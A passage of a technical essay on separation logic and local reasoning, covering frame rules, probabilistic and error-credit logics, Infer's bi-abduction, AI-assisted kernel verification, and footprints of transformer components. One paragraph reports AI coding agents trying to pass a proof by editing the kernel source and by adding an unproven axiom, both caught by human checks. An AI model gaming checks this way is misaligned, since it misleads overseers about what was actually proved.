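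Jensen and Birkedal let the module define its own separation algebra. In this one, a state may contain only the first bit of a pair, only the second, or both. An interpretation I maps each abstract state to an assertion about the heap, and here it maps a pair with both bits to p ↦ b₁ + 2b₂. When P describes a single abstract state σ and Q a single abstract state σ′, the new triple means

for every abstract state φ, {I(σ • φ)} C {I(σ′ • φ)}.

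Suppose cell p contains 3, so both bits are 1, and the client calls set₁(p, 0). The procedure reads the 3, keeps the second bit and writes 2. Here φ is the fact that the second bit is 1, which remains true. If the procedure instead wrote 0 to the cell, it would also set the second bit to 0, and its triple would be false for this φ. The module's author therefore checks once that each procedure preserves every possible abstract frame. Clients can then use the normal frame rule, provided they change the cell only through the module's procedures.

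Treating every bit of memory as a separate cell would not be enough. Jensen imagines a third version of the module, which stores a number that is divisible by 3 when the first bit is true and by 5 when the second is true. In another of his examples, the specification of a procedure that copies a collection guarantees two separate collections, although they may share all their storage until the program modifies one.

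Jensen also specifies a counter that can only increase, so a client may copy the assertion "the counter is at least 3" and give the copies to others. This fiction restricts the module, which cannot have a procedure that frees the counter because no client can know that all copies of the assertion are gone.

### Local writes with distant effects

Sometimes a program's correctness depends partly on the overlap. In the earlier example, the list [3, 2] at y ends in the node that x points to. The write [x] := 5 therefore changes y's list too, so a fact about that list cannot be the frame for the write.

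There is still a way to use a local proof. Let L and L′ describe the cells that C uses, before and after, and let G and G′ describe the whole structure. Then

from {L} C {L′} and G ⇒ L ∗ (L′ −∗ G′) infer {G} C {G′},

provided that C modifies no variable in L′ −∗ G′. The implication means that the structure consists of the cells in L and a remainder, and that this remainder together with new cells satisfying L′ would satisfy G′. The rule follows from the frame rule. With L′ −∗ G′ as the frame, the postcondition is L′ ∗ (L′ −∗ G′), which implies G′. In the example, L is x ↦ 2 and L′ is x ↦ 5, while G and G′ describe both lists.

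According to O'Hearn's 2019 review, Aquinas Hobor and Jules Villard made this pattern into a general principle. They borrowed the word "ramifications" from artificial intelligence, where it means the indirect effects of an action. They used the method to verify programs on graphs, on overlaid structures (such as a list that runs through the nodes of a tree), and on the heap that a garbage collector copies.

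A procedure can mark every node reachable from a given node by calling itself on the left and right neighbours. The call on the left may also mark nodes reachable from the right. The proof of that call can be confined to the left part of the graph, but the prover must also show what the whole graph looks like when only that part has changed. This step involves no commands, only mathematics about graphs, and it places no restriction on other parts of the program. The proof about the code is still local, but the implication from G covers the whole graph, and how hard it is to prove depends on the problem.

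### Statistical independence

Separation can be defined without reference to addresses, which matters for storage that has no cells, such as a residual stream with features in superposition, along slightly overlapping directions. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (Barthe, Hsu and Liao, 2019) does this for programs that make random choices. Its assertions describe the probability distribution of a program's variables, and ∗ means statistical independence. If U[x] means that x is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then U[x] ∗ U[y] holds after x and y are set by separate coin flips. If x is set by a flip and then y := x, U[x] ∧ U[y] holds but U[x] ∗ U[y] does not, because x determines y.

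These programs have no pointers, so the rule of constancy is sound for them. It guarantees that a fact about unmodified variables stays true, but not that those variables are independent of what the command computes. The frame rule guarantees both:

from {φ} C {ψ} infer {φ ∗ η} C {ψ ∗ η}, provided that

- C modifies no variable in η,
- the part of the state that φ describes includes every variable that C may read, and
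- ψ mentions only variables in φ and variables that C is sure to write before it reads them.

If the variables in η are independent of everything C reads, then η still holds after C runs, and its variables are independent of everything ψ describes, including C's results. The theory assumes that every program terminates. Under that assumption, this guarantee is stronger than the heap frame rule's, since a nondeterministic command can leave a cell unchanged and still copy a bit of it into a variable.

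Barthe and colleagues use the logic to prove that some cryptographic methods reveal nothing. The simplest is the one-time pad, which encrypts a bit m with a random key bit k as c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. They prove that if k is uniform and independent of m, then c is also uniform and independent of m, even though the program computes c from m.

However, a value can be independent of each of two others without being independent of the pair, whereas a region of memory that is disjoint from each of two others is disjoint from both together. In the one-time pad, m is independent of c and of k, but someone who knows both can compute m.

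Branching can also destroy independence without changing any variable. Let x and y be the results of two fair coin flips, and let z be true if at least one of them is heads. In a branch that runs only when z is true, x and y are each heads with probability 2/3. Both are heads with probability 1/3, but independence would require 4/9. The rule for random branches therefore requires the condition to be independent of the assertions that the proof carries into the branches.

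The extra conditions on the frame rule can be avoided. *Lilac* (Li, Ahmed and Holtzen, 2023) describes another logic in which ∗ means independence, and its frame rule is identical to the ordinary one. *A Nominal Approach to Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2024) uses an equivalence between two categories to connect Lilac's definition of separation with the usual one in probability theory.

### Error budgets

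A randomised program may be allowed to fail occasionally. Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024), in *Error Credits*, treat the permitted probability of failure as a resource that a proof can divide like memory. Their logic, Eris, builds on Iris. The assertion ↯(ε) means ownership of ε error credits, and it obeys three rules:

- ↯(ε₁) ∗ ↯(ε₂) is equivalent to ↯(ε₁ + ε₂).
- A proof may discard credits.
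- ↯(1) implies false, so a proof that owns a full credit is finished. It only had to show that the program succeeds with probability at least 0.

If {↯(ε)} e {Q} is provable, then the probability that the program e ends with a result that violates Q is at most ε, and so is the probability that it crashes.

Eris has the ordinary frame rule, and credits can be part of the frame. Suppose a caller owns ↯(0.03) and calls a procedure that needs ↯(0.01). The caller keeps ↯(0.02) as the frame and can use it after the call, because the rule guarantees that the procedure uses only the credits it receives. The whole program then fails with probability at most 0.03, whether or not a failure during the call is independent of a failure after it. Here ∗ means only that no credit is used twice.

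Credits can also depend on random results. When a program draws a number, the proof may give each outcome a different budget, as long as the budgets average to the one before the draw. In an example by Aguirre and colleagues, a program draws n from 0 to 3 and returns true if n is 0 or 1. Otherwise it draws a bit k, and it returns true if n + k is 2, returns false if n + k is 3, and runs forever if n + k is 4. At the second draw, the proof needs half a credit to exclude the value of k that leads to false. It therefore needs budgets of 0, 0, ½ and ½ for the four values of n, and their average, ¼, equals the probability that the program returns false.

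Under that bound, a run that never ends counts as a success. Aguirre and colleagues also define a version of Eris in which credits must cover such runs. The example then needs ⅜ of a credit, because it runs forever with probability ⅛.

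## How far has local reasoning carried the verification of real software?

The proofs described so far start from specifications that people wrote. Most existing programs have no specifications, and writing a precondition and a postcondition for every procedure in a million lines of C would take years. The first tool to apply separation logic to programs of that size finds the specifications itself.

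### Finding the missing memory

Calcagno, Distefano, O'Hearn and Yang described the method in 2009, in *Compositional Shape Analysis by Means of Bi-Abduction*. Abduction means looking for an assumption that would make an argument work. Suppose an automatic prover is working through a procedure and reaches a call. It has an assertion A about the heap at that point, and the called procedure has the precondition P. A may lack some of the memory that P requires, and it may also describe memory that P does not mention. The prover therefore looks for two assertions, M and F, such that

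A ∗ M implies P ∗ F.

F is the frame, which the call leaves unchanged. M, the antiframe, describes the memory missing from A. The prover adds M to the precondition of the procedure it is analysing, since only that procedure's callers can supply the memory.

There is a small example in Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction*, a page of documentation for a program analyser that uses this method. Suppose that close has the specification {r ↦ open} close(r) {r ↦ closed}, and the prover has to find a specification for close(x); close(y). It begins with emp:

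```
{ emp }                        missing: x ↦ open    frame: emp
close(x);
{ x ↦ closed }                 missing: y ↦ open    frame: x ↦ closed
close(y)
{ x ↦ closed ∗ y ↦ closed }
```

At the first call, A is emp and P is x ↦ open, so everything P requires is missing. At the second call, the prover has x ↦ closed but needs y ↦ open. It takes y ↦ open as M and keeps x ↦ closed as the frame. By the frame rule, close(x) has no effect on y ↦ open, so the prover can move this requirement back to the start. The result is

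{x ↦ open ∗ y ↦ open} close(x); close(y) {x ↦ closed ∗ y ↦ closed}

The inferred precondition correctly excludes x = y, because the second call would then try to close a resource that is already closed. If the code were close(x); close(x), the second call would need an M for which x ↦ closed ∗ M implies x ↦ open ∗ F. Only an M that contradicts x ↦ closed would work, so the prover finds no usable precondition and Infer reports a possible bug.

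The analysis starts with procedures that call no others, infers their specifications, and uses these to analyse their callers. It never has to process the whole program at once, and after a change it can reuse the results for code that the change does not affect.

A loop that walks down a list would add one more cell to the precondition on every pass, so the tool replaces a chain of cells with a list predicate. This replacement may generalise too far, so Calcagno and his co-authors ran the analysis again from each candidate precondition and discarded any from which it could not prove the code safe.

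The method was tried on large open-source programs, including a version of the Linux kernel with about three million lines of code. The tool found specifications for about 60% of the kernel's procedures, meaning that for each of these it found at least one precondition under which the procedure causes no memory fault. When it failed on one procedure, it could still analyse the others.

Facebook bought the company behind Infer in 2013 and began running the tool on its programmers' code changes. According to O'Hearn's 2019 review, Infer was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook before the code reached users, and Mozilla, Spotify and Amazon Web Services also used it.

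Infer achieves this by proving much less than a full specification would require. It infers each procedure's specification from the code, so if a procedure closes the wrong resource, its specification describes closing the wrong resource. A failed proof may also be a false alarm, since the prover may have missed a valid argument. Infer's developers later built another memory analysis, Pulse, to gradually replace the bi-abductive one. Pulse reports an error only after finding a path through the code that leads to it, which reduces false alarms but does not establish that the remaining code is safe.

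### A kernel verified on a model of the hardware

To prove that a program does what it should, people have to write a specification, and until recently they also wrote most of the proof. O'Hearn's review lists two such proofs that used separation logic. One was the first verification of a file system that survives crashes, and the other was the first verification of a commercial microkernel that can interrupt its own tasks. Both teams used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

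The most detailed recent example is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It runs on eight cores, accepts interrupts while its own code is running, and works with a disk controller that writes to memory independently of the cores. The proof is about the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produced, so a compiler error could not invalidate it.

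The MachCSL framework builds on Iris and treats the processor's registers as resources, like memory cells. For example, one instruction in the lock code puts the number 1 into register a4. Its specification requires ownership of a4 and of the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. It also requires that this instruction be at that address. All other registers and memory are the frame.

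A Hoare triple does not fit a processor, which never finishes and may jump to an interrupt handler between any two instructions. MachCSL therefore specifies a function in a different form. Let P be what the function needs, let Q be what it returns, and let "safe" mean that the machine can continue forever without breaking an invariant. The specification is

P ∗ (Q −∗ safe) implies safe.

The caller supplies P and a proof that the machine can safely continue from Q. The function's proof only has to show that the function's own instructions lead from P to Q without a fault. It therefore doesn't depend on what the caller does next, nor does the caller's proof depend on how the function works.

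Hardware complicates ownership in ways that are not visible in ordinary programs. An interrupt may suspend a thread on core 2, and the scheduler may resume it on core 5, where owning core 2's registers is useless. The proof therefore gives each thread a table of register values that moves with it. A core may also fail to see another core's most recent write, so each lock invariant is relative to a particular view of memory. A core that acquires the lock must have a view recent enough for the invariant to hold.

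The kernel also has to run programs that nobody has verified. For these, Kaashoek and Zeldovich define an invariant that owns the user-level registers and all the memory the program can reach, with arbitrary contents. They then consider every instruction the processor could execute in user mode, and each one either preserves the invariant or passes control to the kernel. Since ownership is exclusive, the program's memory shares no bytes with the kernel's. Their first version of the invariant was wrong because they had assumed that a core running user code is always awake, but RISC-V has an instruction that lets a user program put the core to sleep.

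The final theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem covers every order in which the cores and devices may act, as well as power failures at any moment.

### Global facts in local pieces

File systems are hard to verify with local reasoning because their correctness depends on facts about the whole disk. In xv6, each file has a record called an inode, which stores the number of directory entries that refer to the file. This link count must agree with the contents of every directory, but the kernel locks only the inodes it is using. A proof that had to examine the entire file system at each step would be very cumbersome.

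The proof uses ghost state to divide the global fact. Every directory entry comes with a token for the file it refers to, and the file's inode has an invariant that its link count equals the number of tokens for that file. Suppose directories 3 and 7 each have an entry for file 12, whose link count is 2. Deleting the entry in directory 7 uses up that entry's token and reduces the count to 1, and the proof of this step does not involve directory 3. The token also guarantees that the count was at least 1 before the deletion, so the subtraction cannot take it below zero.

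Reasoning about ownership also shows that a malicious program file cannot make the kernel panic (stop with a fatal error) by causing it to map memory up to an address the kernel already uses. To reach that address while loading the program, the kernel would first have to allocate more physical memory than the machine has. The proof would then include ownership of more memory than exists, which is a contradiction.

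Some facts are harder to divide. To avoid deadlock, each core has to acquire locks in a fixed order, so the specifications must track which locks the core already holds. A function that takes a lock deep inside its code therefore restricts the locks its callers may hold. The kernel also limits how many disk blocks each file operation may log. While the kernel looks up a long path, other processes may delete the directories along it, and the lookup may then have to log several inodes. The lookup stays within the limit only because the deletions have already logged the same blocks, so the proof has to track which blocks have been logged across operations.

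The local specifications also exposed bugs. A function that looks up an inode by its number requires the caller to show that no one can free the inode in the meantime. The proof for path lookup could not meet this requirement because the kernel would follow the ".." entry of a deleted directory and even create new files in one, which could make the kernel panic. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6, along with one in the official RISC-V model and one in the software that translates the model for the proof assistant Lean.

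### What the agents wrote

The proof has about 1.6 million lines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in parallel to write most of it. The project took 102 days, including the time to build MachCSL. Local specifications suit parallel work because an agent can prove one function from the specifications of the functions it calls, without reading their proofs. The researchers planned the framework and designed many of the abstractions, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

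The agents were good at tedious work. A small change to the source code can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break many proofs, and the agents could repair these without much help. But they were bad at choosing abstractions. For the file system, they first wrote specifications about the contents of individual disk blocks, which became long and fragile. They could complete the proofs only after the researchers made them introduce inodes, directories and a file-system tree as abstract objects.

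People had to watch the agents as well as the proof checker. For example, when an agent could not prove the inode allocation function correct, it changed the kernel's source code in one attempt so that the proof would succeed, and in another it added the missing claim as an axiom. The researchers caught the first attempt because the agent had no permission to change the official copy of the kernel, and the second through an automatic report of every axiom the theorem uses. The missing claim was unprovable at the time because another function had a bug.

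The theorem does not cover liveness, the guarantee that something eventually happens, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Running xv6 in an emulator shows that the kernel prints output, but not that every process always makes progress. The theorem also does not rule out information leaks between processes.

The result also depends on the hardware model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared the model's behaviour with that of an emulator, a commercial RISC-V board and a simulated processor design. Such tests can reveal mistakes in the model but cannot rule them out.

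### Is separation logic necessary?

The xv6 proof shows that local reasoning can cover a whole kernel, but the earlier proof of the seL4 microkernel did not rely on it in the same way. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the main seL4 proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

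Klein's team verified the seL4 kernel by refinement. They wrote an abstract description of what the kernel should do and a more detailed model of how it does it, then proved that the C code does only what the model allows and that the model does only what the abstract description allows. Much of the work went into invariants about the state of the whole kernel, which every kernel operation had to preserve. The project had developed a separation logic for C, but the main proof did not use it to divide the kernel's memory among its functions. Later work on seL4 used separation logic more, for example in a proof about the program that sets up a system on top of the kernel.

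| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, including some user programs |
| Lines of proof per line of source | 23 | 240 |
| Effort | about 20 person-years | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |
| Concurrency | one core, interrupts mostly off in the kernel | eight cores, interrupts often on in the kernel |
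| Main way of handling shared state | invariants about the whole kernel | ownership and local invariants |

Local reasoning clearly did not make the xv6 proof short. The comparison is uneven, since Klein's team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, while the xv6 proof covers compiled code, start-up code and the details of how a processor executes an instruction. Still, the drop from years to days must owe much to the agents. Nobody has verified the same kernel both ways, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to separation logic.

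The effort needed to change seL4 is better evidence. Klein and colleagues added a system call that combined several existing ones, and reported that updating the proof took less than one person-week. They also added a new kind of capability, a token that lets a program reply to a message. This changed less than 5% of the code but conflicted with invariants that the rest of the kernel depended on. Repairing the proof took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

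Separation logic would probably have avoided only some of that work. If a change alters a property that many functions rely on, their specifications have to change in any logic. Local reasoning helps when a change affects how one function works but not what its callers may assume. It matters more with concurrency. With one core and few interruptions, an invariant about the whole kernel can be broken during an operation as long as it holds again at the end. With eight cores, some operation is nearly always unfinished, so the proof needs a way to specify which parts of the state are consistent at that moment.

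### Proofs about compiled libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

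EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's theorems about 239 entry points, the small test programs that pass an input to a library. In a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Each theorem replaces a finite number of tests with a proof about all inputs under that size, but it does not cover other ways a program might call the library.

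The proofs run to 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion. Both figures are at least a hundred times the length of the xv6 proof.

Not all of this counts as a success for the frame rule. A program's whole run starts with all of the program's memory and has no caller, so a theorem about it can be stated without a frame. Separation may make such a theorem easier to prove, but a machine could prove it without any specification that a person could reuse for one of the library's procedures.

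Some current projects deliberately avoid separation logic in most of their proofs. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft researchers use AI agents, the tool Aeneas and the proof assistant Lean to verify Rust code for two cryptographic standards, SHA-3 and ML-KEM. Like Verus, Aeneas relies on Rust's ownership rules to keep the heap out of its proofs. It translates safe Rust code into mathematical functions.

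This works only where those rules apply. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* recommends the same route for safe Rust and additional tools for unsafe code. Rust's standard library contains a lot of unsafe code, and in November 2024 Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation began a public contest to verify it, with prizes for solving specific challenges. Contestants may use any of several approved tools, including Kani and VeriFast. VeriFast's proofs cover functions from the library's doubly linked list, which does not fit Rust's ownership rules.

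### What people still have to read

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) forecast that AI would make formal verification much cheaper. It argued that language models suit the task because a proof checker rejects their mistakes, so they have to try again. The proofs of 2026 largely bear this out. The agent that added an axiom is an exception, because a checker accepts any proof that follows from its axioms. Someone must therefore check which axioms a theorem uses and whether it states what they want to know.

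This second task can be difficult. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86 processors, which are more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Before the program's own code begins, the standard C library compares some strings with a routine of 316 instructions, while the equivalent in a simpler library for RISC-V has 14. The theorem guarantees how every run that reaches the program's main function will end. A reader could not tell from the words "formally verified" alone that the theorem allows a run to crash before that point, or that it assumes a particular processor and no outside interference.

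*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is now choosing the specification, the model and the abstractions. There is some evidence that AI can help with this too. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Claude Code write specifications for a set of programming problems. They judged 98.8% of the specifications arguably valid, and 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own test, which requires a proof that the specification is equivalent to a reference one. But these problems are small and come with a description of what each program should do. In xv6, the agents had trouble deciding which concepts to use in specifying a whole file system.

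Kaashoek and Zeldovich could be less careful about the specifications inside the kernel than about the final theorem, because trying to prove the theorem can expose errors in them. Suppose an agent writes a precondition that no heap satisfies, such as x ↦ 3 ∗ x ↦ 3. Any function meets that specification, but no caller can establish the precondition, so the proof of the final theorem will fail if it depends on the call.

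A library has no such final theorem when its users write their own programs around it. They rely on the specifications of its public procedures, and a person has to judge whether those are the right ones. If proofs took little effort, an agent could carry a hundred facts about unchanged memory through every step, but a person would still find a specification that listed them all hard to read. The frame rule allows the specification to omit them.

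## What would count as the footprint of a network component?

Separation logic starts from memory that is already divided into cells with addresses. The activations of a neural network have no such division, so we have to decide what would count as a cell before we can ask whether an attention head has a footprint.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares studying networks to reverse engineering compiled programs. He likens a network's parameters to the program's binary code, its activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable or memory location. A statement such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y represent, so a reverse engineer must work out which parts of memory belong together and what each part stands for. Olah argues that researchers must likewise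 break activations into pieces they can understand separately.

He considers this more important than modularity, the division of a system into components that interact in limited ways. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but he finds the thought of a program without coherent variables terrifying. He thinks understanding a program requires separable variables, while modularity only makes it easier. A footprint involves both, because it limits how one component interacts with the rest, and stating that limit requires dividing the memory into parts.

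The architecture sometimes suggests a division. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related bits together. In an MLP layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and Olah thinks this encourages features to align with neurons, although many neurons respond to several unrelated features. The residual stream has no such operation favouring particular axes. If we rotated the stream and every matrix that interacts with it, the network would behave as before, apart from some details of normalisation.

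### Reading from and writing to the stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformer components as reading from and writing to the residual stream. A component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix. It computes something from the result, then writes by multiplying that output by another matrix and adding the product to the stream.

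GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a stream of 768 numbers at each token position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes each of its heads as having four matrices of 768 by 64 numbers. Two produce queries and keys, which determine how much the head attends to each position. A third produces values, the information the head takes from those positions. The fourth turns the resulting 64 numbers into a vector of 768 numbers.

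A head's output therefore always lies in a write subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The output of each of the three reading matrices depends only on the input's components along 64 directions, so the head's read subspace has at most 192 dimensions. Without normalisation, adding a vector perpendicular to all of these directions to the input would not change the head's output. A neuron reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

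By contrast, a whole MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the directions they read usually span the entire stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that no directions then lie outside the read subspace, so the guarantee about such directions is empty. Even a head may be too small a unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) suggests that several heads may perform one function together to read more information than one head could.

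Elhage and colleagues observe that two heads can easily write to completely separate subspaces and not interact. More precisely, one component cannot directly affect another if the first one's write subspace is perpendicular to the second one's read subspace. Wang measures departures from this condition with a coupling coefficient. If W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, then

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

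where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero exactly when the two subspaces are perpendicular. If their orientation is random, C² averages 1/d in a stream of d dimensions, which is 1/768 for GPT-2 small. The coefficient comes from the weights alone, so it measures how strongly two components could communicate, not whether they do so on a particular text.

Zero coupling is weaker than having separate footprints, because the writer may still affect the reader through a third component, and both may write to the same directions. It also doesn't help much that all writes are additions. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers adding a vector v to the stream at some layer. The resulting change in the later stream is generally not v, because the components in between may read the added vector and write something different.

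### From the locality condition to a definition

The definition developed here applies Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang's locality condition to the residual stream. It is not established in neural network research. The condition's requirements in the residual stream depend on how states combine.

Vector addition, the obvious choice, would give a useless definition because the only local components would be those that add the same vector whatever they read, as with the integers in Raza and Gardner's example.

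The frame may contain the directions that the component reads, whereas a frame in separation logic cannot contain a cell that the command already has. To get the same protection, we can choose d perpendicular axes for the stream, group them into fixed blocks, and use those blocks for every component. The stream is then a heap whose cells are the blocks. A partial state gives the contents of some of the blocks. Two partial states are separate if they have no block in common, and joining them puts their blocks side by side without adding any numbers.

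Let S be a set of blocks. For a component that adds g(x) to the stream, locality amounts to two conditions:

- g(x) is zero in every block outside S.
- g(x) does not change when anything outside S changes.

A component has footprint S exactly when both conditions hold. Suppose a stream has three blocks, A, B and C, of two entries each, and a component multiplies the two entries of A and adds the product to the first entry of B. Its footprint is A and B. If A contains (2, 3) and B contains (1, 0), then B contains (7, 0) afterwards. A frame such as "C contains (4, 5)" remains true, and the result in B does not depend on what C contains.

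Suppose the component writes the product only when the first entry of C is positive. The component still satisfies the first condition, which resembles a modifies clause, but not the second. Its footprint must include C, even though it never changes C.

The entire stream always satisfies the definition, so a footprint is informative only if it is smaller. A smallest footprint always exists, because the blocks shared by any two footprints S and T also form a footprint. If two states agree on the shared blocks, a third state can match the first on S and the second everywhere else. It gives the same output as the first because they agree on S, and the same output as the second because they agree on T.

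A programming language provides a program's addresses, but a researcher has to find the axes of a network's stream. A component's footprint may be small for one choice of axes and cover the whole stream for another. For example, three components might each read and write a single direction in a two-dimensional stream, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. We could rotate the axes to give any one of them a one-dimensional footprint, but we couldn't do this for two at once, because no two of the directions are perpendicular.

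### All inputs, one input and a margin of error

The conditions can hold for every input, for one input, or only approximately. A component might add a·c to b, where a, b and c are separate blocks that each hold one number.

The component's smallest footprint for all inputs is a, b and c. On a particular input where a is 0 and c is 5, the component writes 0. It would still write 0 if c were anything else, so a and b are enough for that input. For a single input, the second condition means that the output stays the same if we keep the contents of S, however we change the rest.

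An input may have no single smallest footprint. If a and c are both 0, then a and b form a footprint, and so do b and c. Block b alone is not a footprint, because changing a and c together can change the output. Changing one block at a time would show no effect from either a or c.

For the approximate version, suppose a is between −0.01 and 0.01, and c is between −1 and 1. The output is always within 0.01 of zero, so we can call a and b a footprint up to an error of 0.01. The claim has to include the range of c, because if c could be 1,000, the output could be 10.

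A footprint for one input corresponds to a Hoare triple whose precondition describes a single state. Such a triple is legitimate but not very useful. A program's footprint can also depend on its state, since the cell that x := [x] reads depends on the value of x. A precondition such as a = 0 covers many inputs and still allows c to be in the frame. So a result about a network could leave out many inputs and still support local reasoning, provided that one can tell when its precondition holds.

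An exact frame holds after any number of steps, but errors in an approximate one can accumulate. If a hundred components each disturb the frame by up to 0.01, the total disturbance may reach 1. The error credits in Eris also add up, and their total limits the chance that the whole program fails, but in a network, later components can magnify an earlier error. Ten components in a row that each double what they read would turn an error of 0.01 into one of about 10.

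### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the stream before each component reads it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two common methods. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries, which is proportional to the vector's length.

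Simply dividing by the length shows the effect on footprints. The vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so its first entry becomes 3/5 = 0.6. If another component writes 12 to the third entry, the length rises to 13 and the scaled first entry falls to 3/13, or about 0.23. A component that reads only the first entry then receives less than half the earlier value, although the first entry of the stream is still 3. The second condition therefore fails for almost every component unless S is the whole stream.

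Elhage and colleagues handle normalisation by moving as much of it as possible into the neighbouring matrices. They can move the subtraction of the average, which is a fixed linear operation, and the learned scale and shift. Only the division remains, and it multiplies everything that a component reads by the same number. Barez and colleagues omit normalisation from their equations on similar grounds, as an approximation for a fixed input. Even for one input, however, the footprint is exact only if we assume that the divisor stays the same, because a change outside S also changes the divisor.

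The damage is limited, though, because the first two entries keep the ratio 3 to 4. A component that depends only on that ratio, or on whether an entry is positive, works as before. We could also treat the length as an extra cell at each position, one that nearly every component reads and nearly every write changes. The set of free addresses is similar in Raza and Gardner's alternative model of memory, because all procedures that allocate must share it.

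An approximate footprint may also be good enough. If the stream has length 100 and another component writes a perpendicular vector of length 5, the new length is about 100.12, so every normalised entry shrinks by only about 0.1%.

### Directions that overlap

Perpendicular blocks cannot accommodate superposition, in which a network stores more features than the stream has dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so a write along one changes what a component reads along another.

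Suppose a component reads one direction, where its signal has strength 1. A hundred other components each write a vector of length 1 that overlaps this direction by 0.1, so each adds either 0.1 or −0.1 to the reading. If the signs are random, the typical size of the total is 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as the signal. If all the signs agree, its size is 10.

An overlap of 0.1 is typical of random directions in 100 dimensions. In 768 dimensions the typical overlap is about 0.036, so a hundred writes would produce noise of about 0.36. Whole subspaces overlap more. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) uses the fact that two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of k/d, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. For the write subspaces of two heads in GPT-2 small, that would be 64/768, or one twelfth. A vector written by one head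 would have, on average, a twelfth of its squared length inside the other head's write subspace.

Noise matters less when few components are active at once. Suppose at most four of the hundred write on any given input, so that they change the reading by no more than 0.4. If a neuron's output stays at zero until its reading exceeds 0.5, they have no effect on that output when the neuron's own signal is absent. The nonlinearity then makes an overlapping component exactly independent of the others, under the precondition that no more than four of them are active. When the signal is present, the reading lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and the output of most kinds of neuron will vary with it.

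Overlap also creates connections that serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights and describes them as essentially noise. In a small transformer trained for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), the direct connections from the token "IN" most strongly favour "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

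Whether a footprint should include such connections depends on its purpose. An explanation of what the network has learned can perhaps leave them out, and Olah and colleagues think this may be acceptable when studying a model's alignment, though they are not fully convinced. A guarantee for all inputs must include them, because somebody may choose an input that makes the noise add up. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

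### More writers than dimensions

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. If each head had its own write subspace of 64 dimensions, the heads would need 9,216 dimensions, but the residual stream has only 768. Twelve heads would fill it, leaving no room for the MLP layers or the token's initial vector. The shortage is worse for neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers typically contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

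So the heads cannot all have private blocks for writing, but some heads' footprints may still be smaller than the whole stream. Components that communicate have to share a block anyway, and a head may use far fewer than 64 dimensions in practice. A network could also reuse blocks at different depths. Programs often reuse memory this way, and can allocate many more cells during a run than the memory can hold at once if they free the old ones.

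Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components free up space. Information added to the stream stays there unless another component removes it, which it can do by writing the negative. Some neurons read and write in nearly opposite directions, which may mean that they subtract what they read. Some heads attend mainly to the current position and also appear to write the negative of what they read there.

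If states join by addition, such erasure corresponds to negativity, Raza and Gardner's term for resources that cancel. We therefore can't tell from the stream alone which writes it contains. A value of 5 along some direction may come from one component that wrote 5, or from two that wrote 8 and −3.

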